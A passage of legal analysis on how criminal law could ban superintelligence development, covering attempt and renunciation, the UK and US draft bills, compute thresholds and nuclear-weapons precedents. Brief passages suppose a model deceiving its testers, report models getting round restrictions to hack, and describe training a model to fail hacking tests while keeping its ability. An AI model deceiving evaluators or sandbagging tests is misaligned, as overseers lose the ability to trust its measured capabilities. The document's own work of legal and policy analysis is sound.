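The forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. It relied on a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, about the acceleration of AI development at the company Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the evidence does not fully support the forecast. METR studied the automation of AI research. An AI that is superhuman at that work might still lack the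 data it needs to become superhuman at everything else, and METR's findings do not show whether it would have that data.

The philosopher Dan Williams takes a position between the two camps. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he separates the prediction that AI will soon automate AI research from the predictions that superintelligence will quickly follow and that it will transform the world almost at once. He sees merit in scepticism but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss these views, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously.

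By contrast, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is weak evidence about current prospects because the survey is more than a year and a half old and asked about scaling current approaches, whereas the new forecasts depend heavily on AI systems doing the research themselves.

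None of these forecasts settles whether a particular company would succeed, or whether its system would meet the British definition.

### Why the dispute matters more to recklessness

In an attempt trial, the jury mainly has to decide what the founders wanted and believed, so forecasts are useful only as background. In 2015, a promise to build a superintelligence within a few years might have sounded like sales talk, but a jury that has heard the forecasts of 2026 will find it easier to believe the founders meant it.

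Recklessness is different because it requires a risk. The chief executive in the earlier example wants an office assistant but knows that her main run might produce a superintelligence. Under ControlAI's draft, the prosecution must show that "there was a substantial risk" that her activities could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. If present methods can neither produce a superintelligence nor bring one closer, she has a good defence. The founders, who wanted a superintelligence, would still be guilty of an attempt.

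Suppose the prosecution's experts put the chance that this run would succeed at 35 per cent, while the defence's experts put it at 1 per cent. A juror who finds them equally convincing might average the estimates to get 18 per cent. Most people would call that a substantial risk of a catastrophe, so disagreement among experts helps the prosecution when jurors average this way.

The executive's barrister would reply that the jury must be sure there was a risk, and cannot be sure while the sceptics may be right. Whether this argument works depends on what "risk" means. If it means the chance that a well-informed person would have estimated at the time, serious disagreement is itself evidence of risk. If it depends on what the method could actually do, a method that could never have produced superintelligence carried no risk, and the executive would be acquitted however carelessly she behaved.

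The first meaning is better for a criminal statute, because people can only act on the information they have. ControlAI's wording allows either meaning. Adding "on the information available at the time" would make the first explicit and would also discourage juries from judging a decision made in 2026 by what scientists had learned by 2029.

The draft avoids part of the dispute through a presumption. If the executive's work is materially connected with a material improvement in a listed skill, such as breaking into computer systems without human direction, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk. It is unclear whether she could rebut this with testimony from sceptical experts. The next subsection, on breaches of safety precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The presumption about risk lacks those words, and a prosecutor would argue that the drafters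 left them out deliberately.

### Halting the main run on day 30

By day 30 the company has completed about a quarter of its main run, or 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than 80 times as many as the pilot used. The founders then switch the run off.

In England, stopping does not undo an attempt. Section 1 of the 1981 Act contains no defence of withdrawal, so the offence is complete once a person with the required intent has gone beyond mere preparation. Prosecutors may still decide not to charge a developer who stops afterwards, or a judge may pass a shorter sentence. Under ControlAI's draft, the judge would have to consider any steps the founders took to limit the risk and any cooperation with the authorities.

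Under section 5.01(4) of the Model Penal Code, a person who has taken a substantial step has a defence to attempt if he "abandoned his effort to commit the crime or otherwise prevented its commission" and the renunciation was voluntary and complete.

The two systems differ less than they appear to. An attempt begins later in English law, so the founders can change their minds during the scaling experiments without having committed one. An attempt begins earlier under the Code, but its defence for people who stop still allows the founders some of that time to change their minds and avoid liability.

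The Code's drafters presented the defence as the prevailing view in American law. Judge Lawrence, in a US military case, cited a leading treatise's response that most of the statements supporting that view were passing remarks or came from concurring and dissenting opinions. The drafters seem to have been reforming the law more than describing it.

Whether the founders qualify depends on why they stopped.

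**They changed their minds.** This is the easiest case. Suppose that on day 29 the half-trained model deceives its testers, and the founders conclude that finishing it would be wrong. Their decision is still voluntary, even though they are reacting to something new, because the deception has not made the crime harder to complete or easier to detect. If they stopped because the model's performance had levelled off, the defence would fail, because the crime would have become harder to complete.

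Renunciation is not voluntary if it is motivated even partly by new circumstances that make detection more likely. A founder with sincere moral doubts therefore loses the defence if a tip-off about a raid the following week also influenced her decision to stop. The general risk of inspection does not count against her, since she knew about it when the project began.

**The founders have run out of money.** An investor refuses to pay the next instalment, and the company can no longer afford the electricity. If the founders stop for this reason, they have not renounced the crime voluntarily, because the lack of money made it harder to complete.

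Renunciation is incomplete if the developer plans to resume at a better time, as the robbers in *Jackson* did when they put off the robbery for a week.

A developer can postpone training for respectable reasons. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed a delay in training the company's next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the main stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. Amodei added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

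Anthropic was not breaking any ban, and it had not started the run. But if the example company stopped on day 30 for the same reasons and planned to resume in six weeks, it would not have renounced the crime, because a developer who postpones a crime, even out of caution, still intends to commit it. If the founders instead decided to resume only if the law one day allowed it, they would have given up the crime, because the later project would be lawful.

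A jury would probably decide which account to believe from the founders' emails, so the burden of proof matters. Under the Code, the accused has to raise the defence, and the prosecution then has to disprove it. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction, the accused must instead prove renunciation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not.

The defence is also personal. If the founders stop the run over the objections of a research director who wants to continue, their change of heart does not protect the director. (Withdrawal from a conspiracy has separate rules.)

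### What to do with the partly trained weights

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers save copies of them during training, so the company could resume its run from day 30. Anyone who obtained the weights, the training software and a similar set of chips could finish the training in about 90 days.

If the founders keep the weights, a court has good reason to doubt that they have completely given up. Selling the weights to another developer would be worse, since it would help someone else to finish. When several people take part in a crime, German law requires more than walking away. Under section 24 of the Criminal Code, a participant escapes punishment for the attempt by voluntarily preventing the crime. If the crime fails for some other reason, the participant must have made voluntary and earnest efforts to prevent it. Founders who left the weights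 on an unguarded server would struggle to meet that standard.

Deleting everything immediately could destroy the evidence of what the company had done. ControlAI's draft makes it a crime to destroy certain records in order to conceal them, and allows the home secretary to order a company to preserve data and systems. If the founders deleted the weights the night before an inspection, they might find it hard to prove that their motive was public safety.

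After a conviction, the British draft requires the court to order the forfeiture of partly trained models, including copies and backups, and then their destruction unless investigators need them. In the United States, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office says the proposed federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. A model that is one quarter trained is unlikely to be a superintelligence, so the agency's power might not cover it.

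A ban should set out a procedure for developers who stop voluntarily. The safest one would be to shut down the run, report it, lock every copy of the weights, and let officials supervise their deletion after recording the evidence. The researchers would still know the stage 4 algorithm, and a court order could not change that.

### Whether the defence rewards calculated stopping

The main argument for the defence is that it gives people a reason to stop. Without it, founders who are already guilty on day 30 gain little in law by switching off the run, and if they finish on day 120 they may have a superintelligence that no court can control. Preventing that is worth forgiving the crime they have already committed.

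ControlAI's draft gives developers a weaker incentive to stop. Each day the activity continues counts as a new offence, for which a court can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover. A company that stops on day 30 avoids up to 90 of these fines, worth four and a half days' turnover in total. The basic fine can reach 10 per cent of annual turnover, or about 36 days' worth. A start-up with no sales would save nothing by stopping, because the daily fines are based on turnover.

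The objection to this defence is that a well-advised company could plan to stop. It could run the project to day 119, switch it off, claim the defence and keep an almost finished system to sell or bargain with. The worry is mostly theoretical for ordinary crimes, because offenders such as burglars rarely consult a lawyer first, but a company with $5 billion will have lawyers who have read the statute.

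However, the lawyers also make the incentive more likely to work, because they can tell the founders on day 30 exactly what they would gain by stopping. It would be sensible to keep the defence but add conditions that deter abuse. If the founders had to report the project and surrender every copy of the weights, they would lose the whole training run by planning to halt on day 119, and would have nothing to sell. Congress would have to write both the defence and these conditions into a federal ban.

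### The self-reporting scheme in the UK bill

Clause 23 of ControlAI's draft would create a limited alternative by requiring the home secretary to make regulations so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting "accidental or unintended occurrences, results, or activities". To benefit, a person who reports would have to show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence.

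This could help the chief executive who wanted an office assistant. If her model unexpectedly developed dangerous abilities, she could report it without assuming she was confessing to a crime punishable by life imprisonment. It would not help the founders, because they built the system on purpose and took no measures to avoid building it.

Another part of the clause requires the regulations to reduce the liability of a person who, before coming under investigation, gives information that materially assists the authorities in dealing with somebody else's offence. A founder who reported the others on day 30 could therefore receive some leniency. If all the founders agreed to stop and reported only themselves, this provision would not help them. Parliament could fix this by extending the scheme to deliberate projects whose owners stop voluntarily and hand over the weights.

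The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the home secretary would have six months to make the regulations. For up to three months, a developer could be guilty of the new offences with no scheme for reporting them.

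## Writing a separate offence for precursor work

Under the English test, the founders might not commit an attempt until the main run is under way, even though they put their purpose in writing at stage 1. A legislature can address this by making the earlier work a separate offence. Prosecutors then need only prove that the accused did what the statute describes, with any mental state it requires, and the court does not have to decide how close the project came to succeeding.

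Several countries have a separate offence for preparing terrorism, and Britain has one for preparing spying and sabotage. These laws punish very early conduct, but only if the accused had a criminal purpose. The British and American bills on superintelligence would also punish early conduct, and for some of it they would not require a criminal purpose.

### How terrorism laws punish preparation

Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence for a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, to engage in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The conduct can be as ordinary as buying a rucksack, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Section 18 of the National Security Act 2023 takes the same approach to sabotage, some kinds of spying and certain other acts for a foreign power.

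A person can be guilty of a preparation offence without having a settled plan. In the Australian case *Lodhi v R* (2006), prosecutors alleged that a Sydney architect had asked a supplier for the prices of chemicals that could make explosives and had collected maps of the electricity grid. His lawyers objected that prosecutors had not specified in the charges what he was going to attack or how. The New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held that they did not have to, because Parliament had meant to cover people who had not yet decided precisely what to do. A jury later convicted him, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

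German law is narrower because section 89a of the Criminal Code lists the conduct that counts as preparing a serious act of violence against the state, such as training with weapons or obtaining essential ingredients for a bomb. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice narrowed the offence further by requiring that the accused had firmly decided to commit the violent act, not just accepted that he might commit it one day.

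A ban on superintelligence could copy section 5 almost word for word. The founders would then be guilty at stage 1, because raising $5 billion for a superintelligence is conduct in preparation for building one. They could escape an attempt charge under *Rizzo* because they had not yet found a method that worked, but under *Lodhi* that would not matter. The German rule would also cover them if the list of conduct included fundraising, but it would probably not cover a board that wanted to see the pilot's results before deciding whether to aim for superintelligence.

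None of these laws would cover the chief executive who wants an office assistant and puts the chance of a superintelligence at 30 per cent. They would also fail against founders who wanted a superintelligence but were careful never to put that aim in writing. Both bills therefore include offences that do not depend on the developer's ultimate goal.

### Resources, skills and accelerants in the UK bill

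The details below come from the draft that ControlAI wrote in May 2026. The group published it again on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) describes the same main elements: a ban, controls on precursors, and negotiations towards an international agreement. The wording is less settled than these elements, because a backbencher can introduce a bill in the Commons with little more than a title, and the full text often appears only shortly before the second reading.

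Clause 4 covers precursor resources, which are measurable inputs to developing a superintelligence. The home secretary must list computing power as one and may add others. Buying a listed resource is not a crime. The company's order for 100,000 chips might appear in a supplier's records, but prosecutors would need another clause to charge anyone over the purchase.

Clause 5 covers precursor skills, abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The home secretary must list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money or credit, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A system has such a skill only if it can exercise the skill "independently", meaning that people contribute little beyond formal approval, or merely provide resources and carry out the system's instructions.

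Some of the definitions cover commercial products. An AI agent that ran a profitable online shop by itself, and could spend the takings on servers and staff, would seem to have the financial skill. High-risk technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", so an AI system that designed delivery vans without human direction might qualify too, if a court thought the vans posed a substantial risk to public safety.

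Clause 6 covers precursor accelerants, which are research objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The home secretary must list automated AI research and development as one, meaning work to enable AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

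The approval rule gives developers an obvious way to avoid liability. At stage 7, the company's AI agents take over the design of the successor system. If an engineer reads and approves each proposal before the next stage begins, the company can argue that its agents lack material autonomy. The engineer may not understand the proposals, and the draft does not require informed approval. A drafter could require that the approver have the ability and time to assess each proposal.

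The algorithm from stage 4 probably falls outside clause 6, because human researchers found it. With Parliament's approval, the home secretary could add "making training more efficient" to the list, but that would cover a lot of ordinary computer science.

### What the UK bill makes a crime

Clause 7 contains the main offence. Its second subsection greatly widens the intentional branch by counting two kinds of precursor work as "activities designed to facilitate" a superintelligence. The first is activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill, and the second is activities that fall within the description of an accelerant.

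Suppose a security firm trains a model to break into networks without human help, so that banks can find their weaknesses before criminals do. The firm has no interest in superintelligence, but it is deliberately improving a listed skill, which clause 7 treats as facilitating superintelligence. The clause also rules out the defence that the work was meant "to produce benefits of any kind". The firm's engineers could face life imprisonment. A court might still require proof that they wanted to bring superintelligence closer, but the wording gives little support for that reading.

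Clause 14 is simpler. It makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities that fall within the description of an accelerant, and the maximum sentence is again life. The prosecution must prove that the accused meant to do the research, but not what the research was for. This is a large departure from the Terrorism Act, under which a man who buys a rucksack for a hiking holiday commits no crime because he has no terrorist purpose.

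Clause 13 makes it a lesser offence, punishable by a fine, for an AI developer to fail to take a prescribed precaution without a reasonable excuse. The home secretary must prescribe the precautions, including filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward precursor skills. Developers must also manage abilities that are "liable to produce transferable gains" in those skills. Programming is probably the hardest example, because a model that gets better at writing software is likely to get better at breaking into it.

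A breach of clause 13 can also help to prove the far more serious reckless offence, which can carry a life sentence. Suppose the regulations require developers to filter hacking guides out of training data, and the chief executive, who only wants a better office assistant, lets her staff skip this step for one dataset. The finished assistant is much better than its predecessor at breaking into networks, which triggers clause 8's presumption of substantial risk. If the missing filter was materially connected with that risk, the breach is enough to establish reckless disregard unless there is evidence to the contrary.

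The court must also consider any extra precautions she took, but clause 8 discounts those meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. Locking the model in a secure data centre would therefore help her much less than limiting what it could learn. This fits a ban whose drafters do not believe anyone can contain a superintelligence.

The draft treats an improvement as material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, but it does not say what the expert should compare the system with. If the comparison is with the untrained model, which can do nothing, every successful training run would count as a material improvement. Comparing the system with the developer's previous model would not work for a company entering the market, because it has no previous model. A fixed baseline, such as the best model on public sale when the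 Act came into force, would solve both problems.

### Errors in the May draft

Clause 20 sets the fine for "an offence under section 13(7)", but clause 13(7) is about how often the home secretary must review an assessment. The offence of failing to take precautions is in clause 13(9). Read literally, the draft provides no penalty for that offence.

Clause 18 sets the penalty for an offence under section 14(1), but clause 14 has no numbered subsections. Clause 6(3) defines material autonomy "for the purposes of subsection (3)", so it refers to itself when it evidently should refer to subsection (2). Clause 6(5) contains the same mistake.

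These slips are easier to fix before a bill passes than afterwards. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that judges may correct an obvious drafting error if they are sure what Parliament meant. Lord Nicholls added that they may decline to do so where the subject calls for strict interpretation, as criminal law does. A judge would probably disregard the error in clause 18, because clause 14 contains only one offence. Defence lawyers would have a better chance with clause 20, because the court would have to replace one subsection with another to punish somebody.

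A prosecution under section 5 of the Terrorism Act needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. ControlAI's draft has no such requirement, so a rival company or campaign group could start a private prosecution against a developer. The Director could take over the case and stop it, but by then the developer might have lost investors.

### The banned traits in the US bill

The American bill, S. 5493, bans systems according to what they can do, and calls the forbidden traits superintelligence precursor characteristics. Del Schlangen wrote in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to hack into computers. According to Roll Call, the list also includes a system's ability to help design nuclear,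 chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, and use only within the company counts as deployment. Including possession makes the offence much broader than one limited to development. Many companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so a student with a copy on a laptop could possess a banned system.

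The phrase "could lead to" is also very loose. A good memory or skill at mathematics could lead to superintelligence. If the six traits are only examples, a developer cannot tell what else the law forbids. American courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague to give people fair notice. Congress could avoid much of this problem by stating that the list is complete.

Even the listed traits need limits. In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook announced Pluribus, a poker program that beat professional players, partly by bluffing. Read literally, the trait of deceiving humans covers Pluribus, though it can only play poker. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and its pause does start only at 10^25 operations. But the ban on traits, as Reason describes it, has no minimum size.

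The ban probably first applies to the example company at stage 5. Once the pilot model exists and deceives its testers, the company has developed a banned system, and it possesses one for as long as it keeps the weights. At stage 1, the founders are raising money for a system that does not exist and so does not display the banned trait, although a prosecutor might argue that "fund" includes paying for a system that will have the trait when finished.

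Reckless violations are also crimes, according to Reason. A developer who has seen earlier models deceive people in tests knows the next one may too. If she trains it anyway, she consciously takes that risk, and a prosecutor would need to show only that the risk was substantial and unjustified.

### Whether the bill would outlaw models already in use

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would criminalise current AI for what future AI might do. He cites the September press release from the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, which said that current models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits, so by the sponsors' account the leading developers would already be breaking the law if the bill were in force.

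This trait in the bill covers systems that "greatly accelerate" the research as well as those that "automate" it. That makes it hard for the sponsors to reply that "automate" means doing the whole job and that a model which helps human researchers does not qualify. METR has credited AI with most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a prosecutor would have some evidence.

A better reply is that the bill ought to cover these models. The sponsors described the two abilities to show that the danger had arrived. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, as saying that the most likely result of the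 present path is an existential catastrophe. Anyone who agrees would give up today's chatbots to avoid it. And if the law exempted every ability that models already have, it would exempt automated research, which may be the ability that matters most.

This reply is consistent, but it turns the bill into a recall of products already in use, and the bill should be written that way. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for building a model before the ban took effect. Congress could punish them for keeping it afterwards, so owners would need a grace period and instructions for deleting or surrendering their copies. When Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994, it let people keep the ones they already owned. A similar exemption for AI would defeat the ban's purpose, because the exempted models could continue the research.

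The British draft avoids part of the objection. It would punish people for improving a model's precursor skills, so a company could generally keep selling a model that already had them. But continuing automated research after the Act came into force would be an offence under clause 14.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for an American AI agency since 2023, opposes the US bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. His post, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), appeared on the day the bill was announced, almost three weeks before it was introduced, so it does not cover the final list of traits.

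### A narrow bill on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. On 6 November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released five days later, he said a "skinny bill" on this subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced plans for a broader bill that would include a temporary ban on recursive AI (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026).

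One advantage of a narrow ban is that it would not cover the student's laptop or the poker program. Another is that a jury could examine how a company organised its research without having to imagine a superintelligence. The ban would apply to the example company at stage 7, when the AI agents take over the design work.

However, the main run at stage 6 would be legal. If enough computing power alone can produce a superintelligence, the company could finish one without breaking the law. The narrow bill therefore rests on the assumption that automated research is the most dangerous route.

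It also needs a definition. When asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, but Schlangen found that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The first of the six traits is too broad for a narrow bill, because it covers any system that greatly accelerates research, even if people make all the decisions.

ControlAI's clause 6 is a better starting point. It lists the work that counts, such as choosing hypotheses or designing training methods, and sets a test of whether people really direct that work. Congress could add informed approval and restrict the crime to research on general-purpose models above a certain size. The offence would then not cover a university group that let an agent tune a small model for spotting tumours.

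### Choosing what triggers the crime

Legislators can base an early offence on the developer's intent, the model's abilities, the aim of the research or the amount of computing used. The table shows when each trigger would first apply to the example company, and to a second company that does the same work but wants to build only an office assistant.

| Trigger | Example company | Office-assistant company |
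|---|---|---|
| Intent to develop a superintelligence | Stage 1, when the founders raise money | Never |
| A listed ability, such as hacking | Stage 5, if the pilot model has it | Stage 5, if the pilot model has it |
| A listed research aim, such as automating AI research | Stage 7, or earlier if staff start building the agents | The same |
| A run of more than 10^25 operations | Stage 6, on the second day of the main run | The same |

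Intent is the only trigger that distinguishes the two companies. It is also the easiest to evade, because the founders can shred their paper and claim to be making office software. Under the other triggers, lying about the purpose wouldn't help, but both companies would be criminally liable.

A computing threshold is the easiest to apply. The main run performs 10^27 operations in 120 days, so it passes 10^24 after 2.9 hours, 10^25 after 1.2 days and 10^26 after 12 days. The MIRI draft agreement would cap training at 10^24, and the US bill's pause starts at 10^25. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, uses 10^26 to define an advanced AI system, according to a summary on the legislation tracker Congress Docket.

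The choice of limit makes little difference to the main run, which exceeds even the highest one after 10 per cent of its computing. It matters much more for the pilot, which uses 3 × 10^24 operations, above the lowest limit but well below the other two. The 40 scaling experiments use about 10^21 operations each, far below all three limits.

Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed limit. The company would have to make its training 100 times as efficient to get the main run's result from 10^25 operations. Seven discoveries like the one in stage 4, which halves the computing needed, would be enough, since together they would cut it by a factor of 128. A regulator could respond by lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more ordinary products under it. Even 10^25 is not especially high by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25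 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

Some campaigners would rather ban the outcome, for example by prohibiting "any system that could cause human extinction". Such a ban would be hard to enforce or obey. Every developer's lawyers will read the statute to find out what the company can still do. If it mentions only extinction, they can argue that the company's tests show its system has no such ability. The prosecution would then have to prove them wrong, which it could hardly do by experiment. Even a developer who wanted to comply would not know when to stop.

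Lists have the opposite weakness, because companies can comply with the wording while defeating its purpose. The 1994 US assault weapons ban named particular guns and also listed features, such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed enough of those features to comply and kept selling very similar rifles. A developer could similarly train a model to fail hacking tests while leaving most of its hacking ability intact.

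It would be sensible to use different triggers for different penalties. An intent offence modelled on section 5 could carry a long prison sentence, because it applies only to people trying to build what the law forbids. Listed abilities and computing limits are better suited to smaller penalties or to deciding who needs permission, because they also apply to people making office assistants. The UK draft does this with its precautions in clause 13, but clauses 7 and 14 allow a life sentence for precursor work that may have nothing to do with superintelligence.

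### Attempting to prepare

Making precursor work an offence usually also criminalises even earlier conduct. In England, the general laws of attempt and conspiracy would apply to the new offence, because neither exempts offences that already consist of preparation.

Suppose two researchers agree over lunch to build agents that will design training methods without human approval. Under ControlAI's draft, they have conspired to commit the accelerant offence before writing any code, and the maximum sentence is life. The agents would not be a superintelligence, and the researchers may not want to build one.

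Prosecutors do bring charges of this kind. In 2009 a Sydney jury convicted five men of conspiring to do acts in preparation for a terrorist act, and the longest sentence was 28 years. The prosecution in that case had to connect the agreement to terrorism, but a prosecutor would not have to connect the two researchers' agreement to a plan for superintelligence.

Adding attempt to an offence like section 5 changes little, because "any conduct in preparation" already covers nearly every step. It makes more difference to the US bill, where the offence of developing a system with a banned trait is complete only when such a system exists, perhaps at stage 5. If the bill's attempt clause also covers the ban on traits, a company that wants its pilot model to have a banned trait could be guilty of attempt once it takes a substantial step towards training that model. The scaling experiments at stage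 3 would probably be enough, and the chip order at stage 2 might be.

It is less clear whether a person can attempt the reckless offence in the UK bill. Suppose the police arrest the chief executive just before she starts her main run, and a court finds that her work had carried no substantial risk up to then. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 3 of 1992)*, the Court of Appeal held that men who threw petrol bombs towards an occupied car and missed could be guilty of attempted aggravated arson if they intended to damage property and were reckless about endangering life. By the same reasoning, the executive could be guilty because she intended to start the run and was reckless about what it might produce. But in *R v Pace* (2014) the court required intent for every element of the attempted crime, and on that view she would be acquitted.

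Parliament should settle in the bill whether attempt and conspiracy apply to precursor offences, rather than leave the question to a trial. The simplest rule would be to exclude both for precursor offences that do not require an intent to develop superintelligence. The police could still act early against the founders, whose purpose is clear, but the two researchers at lunch would commit no crime until they started work.

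Early offences also need a provision for people who change their minds, because the earlier a crime begins, the larger the share of offenders who would have stopped on their own. Under section 89a of the German code, a court may reduce the sentence or impose none if the accused voluntarily gives up the preparation and removes or substantially reduces the danger they created. English law has no equivalent provision for the section 5 offence. ControlAI's draft offers only the limited reporting scheme in clause 23, so it gives people little reason to stop once they have started.

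## Using the laws against nuclear weapons development as a model

Nuclear weapons law already punishes people for working on a technology long before it is usable. Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the US bill, describe its 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* repeated the comparison in September 2026.

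The comparison is wrong for the main American offence. A person who helps to develop an atomic weapon faces at least 25 years in prison, five years more than the maximum the bill would allow for developing a superintelligence.

### Four nuclear statutes

The main offence, in section 2122 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, covers anyone who "knowingly" participates in the development of an atomic weapon, or who makes, acquires or possesses one. Section 2272 of the same title sets the penalty for the offence, and for attempting or conspiring to commit it, at 25 years to life in prison. Congress added the wording on development and the 25-year minimum in December 2004. Before then, the maximum was ten years, or life for a person who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

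The 20-year figure does match another federal crime, set out in OpenJurist's *18 USC 832*, which covers anyone who willfully takes part in the nuclear weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power" or knowingly gives that programme material support. A foreign terrorist power is a designated terrorist organisation or a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. Section 832 therefore concerns helping someone else's programme. Prosecutors would use section 2122 against a company that tried to build its own bomb in the United States, so that section is the closer parallel to a company building its own superintelligence.

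The maximum is also twenty years for breaking some minor rules of the Atomic Energy Act with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The sponsors' phrase "related to" is broad enough to cover either provision, but most readers will think of the main offence.

In Britain, section 47 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* carries a maximum of life imprisonment. Section 19 of Germany's *War Weapons Control Act* is much more lenient, and currently sets a range of one to five years for the basic offence (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024).

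| Law | Conduct | Mental state | Attempt and conspiracy | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272 | Participating in development; making, acquiring or possessing a weapon | Knowledge | Same penalty as the full offence | 25 years to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Taking part in or supporting a foreign terrorist power's programme | Willful participation or knowing support | Same penalty as the full offence | Up to 20 years |
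| UK section 47 | Developing or producing a weapon, or participating in either | For participation, knowledge or reason to believe | General law applies | Up to life |
| German section 19 | Developing, producing or trading; inducing or encouraging others | Intention, with lower penalties for negligence | General law applies | One to five years; at least two if aggravated |

The British statute defines participation broadly. A person participates by doing anything that facilitates someone else's development of "the capability to produce or use a nuclear weapon", if they know or have reason to believe that it has or will have that effect. This applies even if the other person has not built anything and the helper does not want a bomb to exist.

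The German word translated as "encourages" is almost as broad. In a submission published by the United Nations, Germany explained that in the parallel ban on biological weapons, the word means any supportive action, such as supplying systems. According to its 2004 report to the United Nations, Germany repeatedly tightened its laws after it emerged in 1989 that a German manufacturer had supplied a chemical weapons factory in Libya.

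### The Los Alamos sting

From 1979 to 1988, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni was a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. His wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, was a technical writer and editor there until 2010. The Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010) describes the allegations against them.

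In March 2008 Mascheroni began talking to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He said he could help Venezuela develop a bomb within ten years, with a secret underground reactor to produce the plutonium and an ordinary one above ground for electricity. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), he offered to design 40 weapons and supervise their construction.

The agent sent Mascheroni 12 questions that supposedly came from Venezuelan soldiers and scientists. In November 2008 Mascheroni left a disk at a post office box. The disk held a coded 132-page document called "A Deterrence Program for Venezuela". His wife had edited the document, and he wanted $793,000 for it. The agent paid him $20,000 in cash the following June, and in July Mascheroni delivered another 39 pages.

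No Venezuelan programme was involved, and prosecutors did not allege that Venezuela had sought or received anything. A grand jury still indicted the couple in September 2010 on 22 counts, including conspiring and attempting to participate in the development of an atomic weapon. The fictitious buyer did not in principle prevent an attempt charge, because impossibility is generally no defence to a federal attempt. The 20-year statute would not have applied even if the buyer had been real, because Venezuela was not on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism.

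The case ended in June 2013 with guilty pleas, but neither defendant pleaded guilty to the charges of developing a weapon. The Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty* lists the crimes they admitted. Mascheroni admitted communicating Restricted Data (classified information about nuclear weapons and the materials for them), keeping national defence information, converting government property and lying to the FBI. His wife admitted conspiracy to communicate Restricted Data and making false statements.

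She received a year and a day in prison in August 2014. The judge gave him 60 months the following January, when he was 79, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015). A conviction on the development charges would have carried a sentence of at least 25 years.

The government probably agreed to the deal in part to avoid a trial about classified weapons data. The prosecution may also have been less straightforward than it looked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Los Alamos Physicist Charged with Selling Nuke Info* described the underlying story as so twisted that it might never be fully clarified.

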